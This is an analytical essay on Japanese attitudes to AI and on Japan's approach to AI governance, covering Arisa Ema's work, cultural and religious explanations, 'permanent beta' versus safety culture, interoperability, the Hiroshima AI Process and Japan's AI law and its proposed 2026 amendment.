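Rights don't run out, so giving a robot a standing in society doesn't logically take anything away from a person, but governments have limited attention. An example in Danit Gal's essay in Ema's special issue illustrates this, although Gal uses it to make a different point. Shibuya, a ward of Tokyo, gave residency to a Microsoft chatbot modelled on a seven-year-old boy. Gal also writes that robots and AI would lessen Japan's need for immigrant workers, a contentious subject there. A ward that welcomes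 a chatbot has to provide almost nothing for it, not even a school place. Immigrants ask for much more, and robots and AI make it easier for politicians to put off decisions about immigration.

Ema's objection leaves out another risk, that people may use a humanlike machine to escape blame. She described a case to APF Canada without connecting it to the article. In November 2019 a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo, who was also a director of an AI company, posted racist opinions about the company's hiring policy and then claimed that machine learning had created the comments. Three Japanese academic communities in machine learning responded with a statement that the technology is nothing more than a tool to assist human decisions. That description is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a quasi-member of society. Japanese AI researchers published both descriptions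 within three years, so neither can be treated as the settled Japanese view of what AI is.

### Hibari Misora

Around the same time, developers used AI to produce new performances by Hibari Misora, a popular singer who had died 30 years earlier. In another project, developers aimed to create a new story and characters in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the late creator of the robot hero Astro Boy. Ema said in 2020 that the Misora system was controversial, and that JSAI's ethics committee was planning a symposium with people from both projects.

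Ema objected to "calling back the deceased and adding new features", which she thought raised ethical and social questions as well as legal ones. The added features distinguish these projects from old recordings. A singer who makes a record chooses the song and how to sing it, but nobody can ask Misora whether she would have sung a new one. An heir can give legal permission, but that may not settle whether the performance is really Misora's or whether her admirers should want it.

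Ema said that similar discussions were going on around the world, so she didn't treat the unease as uniquely Japanese. She saw ethical and social problems in having AI continue the work of Astro Boy's creator. This complicates the explanation writers often give, that the Japanese are at ease with intelligent machines because of Astro Boy.

### History, comics and religion

When APF Canada asked what was unique about Japan's attitude to AI, Ema pointed to its researchers and its popular culture. She said Japan's AI research community grew up during an earlier boom in the 1980s, when academics were interested in philosophical questions about human nature and intelligence as well as in applications. Apart from people who joined in the mid-to-late 2010s, its researchers still care more about those questions, she said. She added that Japan has many comics and animations that treat AI and robots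 as part of society. Her answer fits the ninth article well and does not involve religion.

Gal starts with religion. She describes Japan as "uniquely AI-embracing" and gives techno-animism as one of several causes. In Japanese Buddhism, on her account, everything has the nature of Buddha and so the potential for enlightenment, and in Shinto the spirits of gods and heroes may live in objects. People raised with these traditions should therefore find it easier to give a machine a place in their lives. Her examples include an android that delivers Buddhist sermons, funerals for defunct robot dogs, and a humanoid robot whose makers took it to a Shinto shrine to pray for its safety and the industry's success.

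Gal adds popular culture, government policy and a shrinking population, and says that no single cause is enough. She also warns that if Japan aligns too closely with a mostly Western consensus, it could push its own heritage to the margins. But if that heritage is as she describes it, there should be stronger evidence for it than she gives. A robot's funeral shows that its owner and a priest thought a ceremony fitting, but people hold ceremonies for many reasons. Gal mentions that Shinto rites extend to cars as well, which few people take as evidence that Japanese drivers regard their cars as members of society.

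She also reports that over 3,700 people in Japan had sought certificates of marriage to a holographic character, and calls this a pinnacle of AI's cultural integration. But that is roughly three in every 100,000 people in a country of about 125 million, so it is very little evidence about the rest of the population.

Japanese traditions also disagree with one another. Yukichi Fukuzawa, a leading writer of Japan's modernisation after 1868, attacked the belief that spirits animate objects. Religion is also a poor explanation for disagreement within Japan, because the people who liked Gatebox and the people who disliked it live among the same shrines and temples. Even a correct explanation of why people accept robots wouldn't show that they are right to. That would require arguments, such as those that Japanese philosophers like Watsuji Tetsurō have made about the individual and the community,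 which a reader in any country can accept or reject.

The parliamentary report suggests a simpler reason for any optimism. Its introduction notes that Japanese policy presents AI and robotics as an answer to an ageing population and a shrinking workforce, while in the United States and Europe the widening gap between rich and poor has drawn particular attention. People who worry that there will be nobody to look after them may well see a robot differently from people who worry about losing their jobs. If so, the Japanese attitude depends on the labour market and could change within a decade.

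### What people in Japan tell researchers

Surveys don't yet help much in choosing between these explanations. In a survey published in 2016 and summarised by Dotan (2022) in *Global AI Ethics*, Ema and her colleagues asked which activities were most suitable for AI to carry out without human supervision. Respondents favoured driving, disaster prevention and military activities, and the popular reasons were fewer mistakes and greater reliability. They had little confidence that the government could prevent misuse of AI, although the general public had more than the other groups.

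These reasons are practical and don't suggest that the respondents think of machines as companions. Dotan's list of activities leaves out nursing, which the survey also covered. Someone who picks driving as the most suitable task on a list may still not want to ride in a driverless car. The survey covered only one country, so it can't show that the Japanese differ from anyone else. Its respondents also answered years before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

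Dotan also cites an Ipsos survey which found that people in developing countries were much more likely to trust AI than people in rich ones. This pattern does not match the division between East and West, and it gives no reason to expect people in Japan, a rich country, to be especially trusting of AI.

Ema's complaint about whose experience counts applies to this research too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. The United States was the subject of 28.3 per cent of them and Japan of 6 per cent, or about 15. Only about one in ten compared several countries. It also found that people's views depend heavily on how AI is used. They tend to be more supportive when AI assists a doctor's diagnosis, for example, and more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. A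 single score for how much "the Japanese" like AI would hide most of these differences, just as an average of the two hotels would.

### Japan and the rest of Asia

Ema's Japanese cases don't represent Asia as a whole, and she doesn't claim they do. In her introduction to the special issue, she includes East Asia and Southeast Asia in a list of regions but doesn't discuss them further. She writes that foreigners have surprisingly high expectations of Japan, which she describes as an island nation in Asia with the world's third largest economy. Those expectations could easily lead people at international meetings to treat Japan as the region's representative. Japan's wealth, ageing population and long history of robotics make it an unlikely guide to what people in Indonesia or Bangladesh want from AI.

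Her more recent work, which still mostly compares Japan with Europe, concerns avatar robots. A person controls these robots from a distance, so a pupil who is too ill to leave home can take part in a lesson. In 2023 her project held a discussion of their use in schools in Norway, Denmark, Germany and Japan, and in 2024 she published a book for young Japanese readers on how to get along with them. There is less to argue about over whether these robots belong in society, because the pupil using one already does. The teacher still has to decide how to treat the robot on the desk as a member of the class.

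## How cultural differences should enter AI rules

Ema also uses "culture" to mean the working habits of an industry. Her 2023 working paper on AI governance lists a clash between two such cultures as one of the three main problems to solve in governing AI.

### Permanent beta and safety culture

She writes that software developers tend to treat their products as a "permanent beta", a test version that never becomes final. A company releases a phone app with some faults, hears about them from users and sends out an update. Machine learning strengthens this habit because a system can keep learning after its release. Sales forecasts improve when they are updated with each new season's figures, and forecasts built on older data stopped working when Covid-19 changed what people bought. But constant learning leaves little time to check the data. A skewed batch can distort the system's results,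 or the system can fit its past data so closely that it fails on anything new.

Medicine and transport have a "safety culture", in which even a small fault may be unacceptable. Drug developers run repeated trials before they sell anything, and self-driving cars spent years in restricted zones before they reached public roads. Ema grants that doctors and engineers also revise their products in the long run, but software companies revise much faster and expect from the start to release products with faults and fix them later.

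She thinks safety culture is especially strong in Japan, and compares it to tapping a stone bridge before crossing. She also connects it with the complaint that Japanese manufacturers win on technology and lose in business. She doesn't compare Japan with other countries. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) puts the use of generative AI at 8.9 per cent in medicine, care and welfare, and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport. These low figures fit her view, but the reason could just as well be that nurses and drivers do a lot of physical work that a text generator can't help with.

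The two habits call for different rules. Permanent beta suits what Japan's economy ministry called "agile governance" in 2021, in which officials, companies and citizens keep setting goals, checking results and adjusting, using guidelines and supervised trials. Safety culture needs proof before release and stable requirements. Ema sees a practical problem with the agile approach, because people can't keep up with laws that change all the time, so she favours soft law for fast-moving AI. Soft law is easier to accept for a shopping app than for a ventilator, and she agrees that some fields earn trust by checking that something is safe before going ahead. Users' expectations matter too, because a patient who sees a diagnostic program as a medical device will judge its mistakes more harshly than one who sees it as an app.

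Nationality matters less in this sense of culture. A surgeon in Osaka may agree about testing more readily with a surgeon in Oslo than with a local app developer, so rules that accounted only for national differences would miss differences between professions.

### Why incompatible tools cost Japan so much

Many Japanese companies sell to other companies. One may build an AI model, another may put it into a service, and a third may sell that service to the business whose staff will use it. Ema worries about the vendor in the middle, whose customers may each demand a different method of checking the same system. By 2023, Singapore had a testing kit, Canada had an impact assessment, and New York City was discussing audits of hiring software. Hospitals and banks already had their own rules, which the new ones could duplicate.

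Small firms would suffer most, since they can't easily pay for internal auditors and a complaints desk. Ema thinks some might tell inspectors that a product contains no AI and is only a slight improvement on the last one. Others might undercut careful competitors by ignoring the agreed values. And if governments buy only from companies that have AI principles, the principles keep small companies out. In a footnote, she calls this ironic because the principles are supposed to promote inclusion. She presents these as risks and names no firm that has hidden its use of AI or ignored the values.

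### "As far as possible"

Ema writes that no country or organisation can impose its standards on the others, for political, technical and social reasons. But AI products still cross borders. She therefore argues that countries should keep their own rules but make them work together as far as possible, which policymakers call interoperability.

The premise is too strong as stated. A country with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there, and Japan now plans to do so itself. A weaker premise, that no country can decide how another runs its hospitals and schools, is harder to dispute and nearly enough to support Ema's argument.

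Ema records how "as far as possible" was added as an example of how people reach agreement. Her project at the University of Tokyo interviewed nearly 40 experts one by one. On 6 and 7 March 2023, it held a workshop for nearly 30 people, including officials, lawyers, researchers and staff of large and small companies, with guests from the OECD's AI observatory and the Partnership on AI. They agreed on the substance first, then added the phrase while adjusting the wording, once in the basic policies and once in the proposed actions. Ema doesn't say who wanted it.

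The result was the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023), addressed to that year's G7 summit in Hiroshima. Ema edited it and served as rapporteur, but it is a negotiated text. It has two foundations: AI should comply with fundamental human rights and democratic values, and people who put principles into practice should respect the institutional, social and cultural context "while ensuring commonality as much as possible". On that basis, it calls for adopting international standards "where possible", studying how humans and AI work together, teaching people to use and govern AI, and supporting forums for discussion.

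In both places, "as far as possible" limits what countries must have in common. Nothing similar limits the respect for local context, so a government that finds a common standard inconvenient can use local context as an excuse. The first foundation has no such qualifier, and local custom is no defence for violating human rights. That partly answers the African speakers' point about communities that decide for their members, since a chief could not force treatment on a patient. It leaves open whether an adult may freely leave the decision to the chief, and people who all believe in human rights could disagree about that.

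### One product in two countries

An invented case shows how interoperability can help a company. A small firm in Osaka sells hospitals in two countries software that marks suspicious shadows on chest X-rays. The first country lets the firm update the software every month if it tests each version and keeps records. The second must approve each version in advance, which takes six months. The first requires 40 tests and the second 35. Twenty-five of the tests in each country examine the same things but use different definitions and formats.

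If the rules are incompatible, the firm runs 75 tests. If the two regulators agree on definitions and formats, it can run the 25 shared tests once and send the results to both, for a total of 50. This saves a third of the work without either country changing its law or its pass mark. But by the time the second country approves January's version, hospitals in the first are using July's. Even with interoperable rules, each country must still choose between giving patients newer software (permanent beta) and giving them software that a regulator has checked beforehand (safety culture).

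The firm would save more if the second country accepted the first one's approval. This is called mutual recognition, and it is riskier because a careless regulator's mistakes would then affect patients abroad. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) distinguishes mutual recognition from interoperability, which it describes as letting different rules coexist and work together. A footnote adds that a product developed and used across several countries must still conform to the law of some country.

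### The Hiroshima AI Process

That second set of recommendations came out in September 2023. Ema prepared it with three outside experts, who sent a draft to people in industry, universities and government and held an online meeting about it on 3 August. They wrote it for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort on advanced AI that followed the summit. They asked the G7 to set up continuing multistakeholder forums, promote interoperability between frameworks, and clarify who is responsible for what, from an AI model's design to its use.

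The group used "disciplines" to mean everything that restrains a company, including laws, investors and reputation. For dealings between companies, it relied mainly on contracts, but it wanted public bodies to watch for unfair ones, since many contracts are between a start-up and a large corporation. It suggested compensation funds for accidents in which nobody can establish who is to blame, and it accepted that some risks may need new legislation. According to one footnote, Japanese guidelines are thought to influence businesses strongly even when nobody can enforce them. If so, soft law is a sensible choice for Japan, but it is doubtful advice for countries where companies ignore guidelines.

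The G7's digital ministers had already adopted their own plan on 30 April 2023, a month after the first recommendations. The G7 (2023) text overlaps with them in places:

| Subject | March recommendations | G7 ministers' plan |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Adopt them where possible | Encourage their use and help more people take part in writing them |
| National frameworks | Respect the local context, with as much in common as possible | Promote interoperability |
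| Culture | Part of the context to respect | Not mentioned |
| Poorer countries | Make standards easy for vulnerable countries to adopt | Engage with developing economies so that they adopt the OECD principles |

The overlap doesn't prove that Ema's group influenced the ministers. The United States and the European Union had already agreed in December 2022 to work on common terms and risk tools, and her project took up interoperability because it expected the G7 to discuss it. The ministers included the part that helps companies work across borders but left out the part about culture. They also treated developing countries as future adopters of principles that a group of mostly rich countries had written, much as the African speakers had complained.

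The process later produced an international code of conduct. According to Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Japan's 2024 guidelines for business follow this code, and in May 2024 Japan set up a Friends Group that also serves its outreach to the Global South. Officials still work with the process, which *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026) lists among the subjects of talks between Japan and South Korea on 21 October 2026. The G7 has shifted its attention towards security. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the most capable AI models, and *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that setting up a high-level expert group is now an option.

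### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025. The law created a headquarters under the prime minister and called for companies to cooperate with government policy, but Ichikawa notes that it contained no new regulations or penalties. It allows officials only to investigate and offer guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

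This is now changing. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline of an amendment that would oblige providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the government. It covers systems that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism, for example with chemical or biological weapons. Foreign companies would also have to comply, and penalties would apply only to providers that defied an order or a demand for a report. Kyodo reported that by 29 November the government had settled the outline, including a duty to report serious incidents.

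Japan is moving from permanent beta towards safety culture for the most powerful AI systems, while most other AI stays under soft law. The September 2023 recommendations allowed for such a step. The outline is a government proposal and can't be attributed to Ema.

### Does culture explain Japan's choices?

Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University who had commented on both sets of recommendations, attributes Japan's preference for soft law mainly to a lack of anxiety about future machines, since people who don't fear AI see little reason to restrict it in advance. The argument resembles Gal's about Shinto, Buddhism and popular culture, but adds a contrast with Christians, who on this account believe only God can create intelligent beings and so consider building one blasphemous and dangerous.

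Ichikawa also counted sentences about governance in official AI strategies. They made up 65 per cent of a European Union white paper, 26 per cent of an American government website, 24 per cent of the British strategy and 2.5 per cent of the Japanese one. These documents had different purposes, and Japan had put much of its governance policy into separate guidelines. Even if the percentages were comparable, they wouldn't fit the religious explanation well. The European Union and the United States, both largely Christian by tradition, differ by 39 percentage points, while the United States and Japan differ by 23.5.

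The 2026 amendment is even harder to reconcile with the view that the Japanese don't fear AI running out of control. Kyodo reports that one of its aims is to guard against this, and the amendment came after eighteen months in which AI changed but Japan's religions did not.

Ichikawa's other reasons are more convincing. Precautionary rules are difficult to enact in the Japanese legal system, and most Japanese companies follow guidelines anyway. Japan promotes interoperability because it can't set standards through market power, as the United States can, or lead standardisation, as the European Union does. When the ruling party proposed a law in 2024, it mainly wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

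Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* also gives a political explanation for the choice of soft law. One of the three unnamed committee members Wright interviewed recalled that the computer scientists thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while the legal scholars insisted that they must. The drafters compromised on abstract principles and soft law, which both sides could accept. So some of the Japanese experts did expect humans to lose control of AI.

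The interviewees disagreed about whether the documents contain anything specifically Japanese, but Hatakeyama and Oiso (2023) give culture a larger role. Their *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質* compares the communications ministry's two guidelines with a Council of Europe review of 116 documents from around the world. The guidelines cover ten of the review's eleven themes, omitting only solidarity, which the researchers regard as a European idea. But the researchers found differences within the shared themes. The Japanese guidelines present AI as a solution to environmental and social problems without mentioning its energy use. They ask consumers to inform themselves but give them no right to challenge a decision. They also warn that people who grow too fond of a pet robot may tell it their secrets, which the researchers single out as a danger specific to AI.

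Hatakeyama and Oiso attribute such differences to local circumstances, ways of thinking and the passage of time. Ways of thinking come closest to culture in the usual sense. The main example they give of a difference in thinking is whether an AI can bear responsibility or deserve trust. They think some Japanese passages are written as if it can, but they also quote a footnote in the 2019 guidelines that says people should not treat AI like a human being.

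They also noticed that the guidelines don't discuss military use, which they attribute to the near absence of debate in Japan about AI and national security. The Social Principles don't mention military use either, but the council behind them debated a ban on military AI before dropping it. Readers who only compare the documents can't tell whether a value is missing because nobody held it or because the drafters removed it.

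### Protecting differences or weak rules

Wright bases the charge of ethics-washing partly on the mismatch between the Japanese state's principles and its appointments. The government celebrates diversity in its principles, yet all nine programme managers of its flagship "Moonshot" research programme were Japanese men, and men made up 95 per cent of the conference that wrote the ministry's guidelines. This shows that the government didn't live up to its principles, but not that officials wrote them to mislead. Still, because the principles aren't binding, the people the government fails have no way to enforce them.

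Ema warns that AI ethics can be a smokescreen, and she applies that warning to herself. In her commentary for Ema and colleagues, she also writes that industry pays for many studies of AI ethics and governance. Her own projects are close to industry too. The Institute for Future Initiatives discloses that the March recommendations drew on joint research with companies and government officials. Of the 35 people it names as having given feedback, several work for companies, and none lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The recommendations may still be right, but the phrase "as far as possible" suits both countries with different traditions and companies that would rather not change.

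Whether interoperability protects something valuable depends on why the rules differ. In the X-ray case, the second country approves software slowly because it gives more weight to safety, and it should be free to do so. A third country might have no tests because it can't afford inspectors, or because the vendor talked its government out of them. Calling that lack of tests a cultural context would protect the vendor. The recommendations include a human rights minimum and monitoring of unfair contracts, but they give no international body the power to enforce either.

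Governments could at least state their reasons when they depart from a common standard, so that the people affected can dispute them. Ema similarly asks anyone who criticises another country's technology to give their reasons. Governments could also publish what goes wrong. If Japan's new duty to report serious incidents becomes law and other countries collect similar reports, people could begin to check whether lighter rules lead to more harm.
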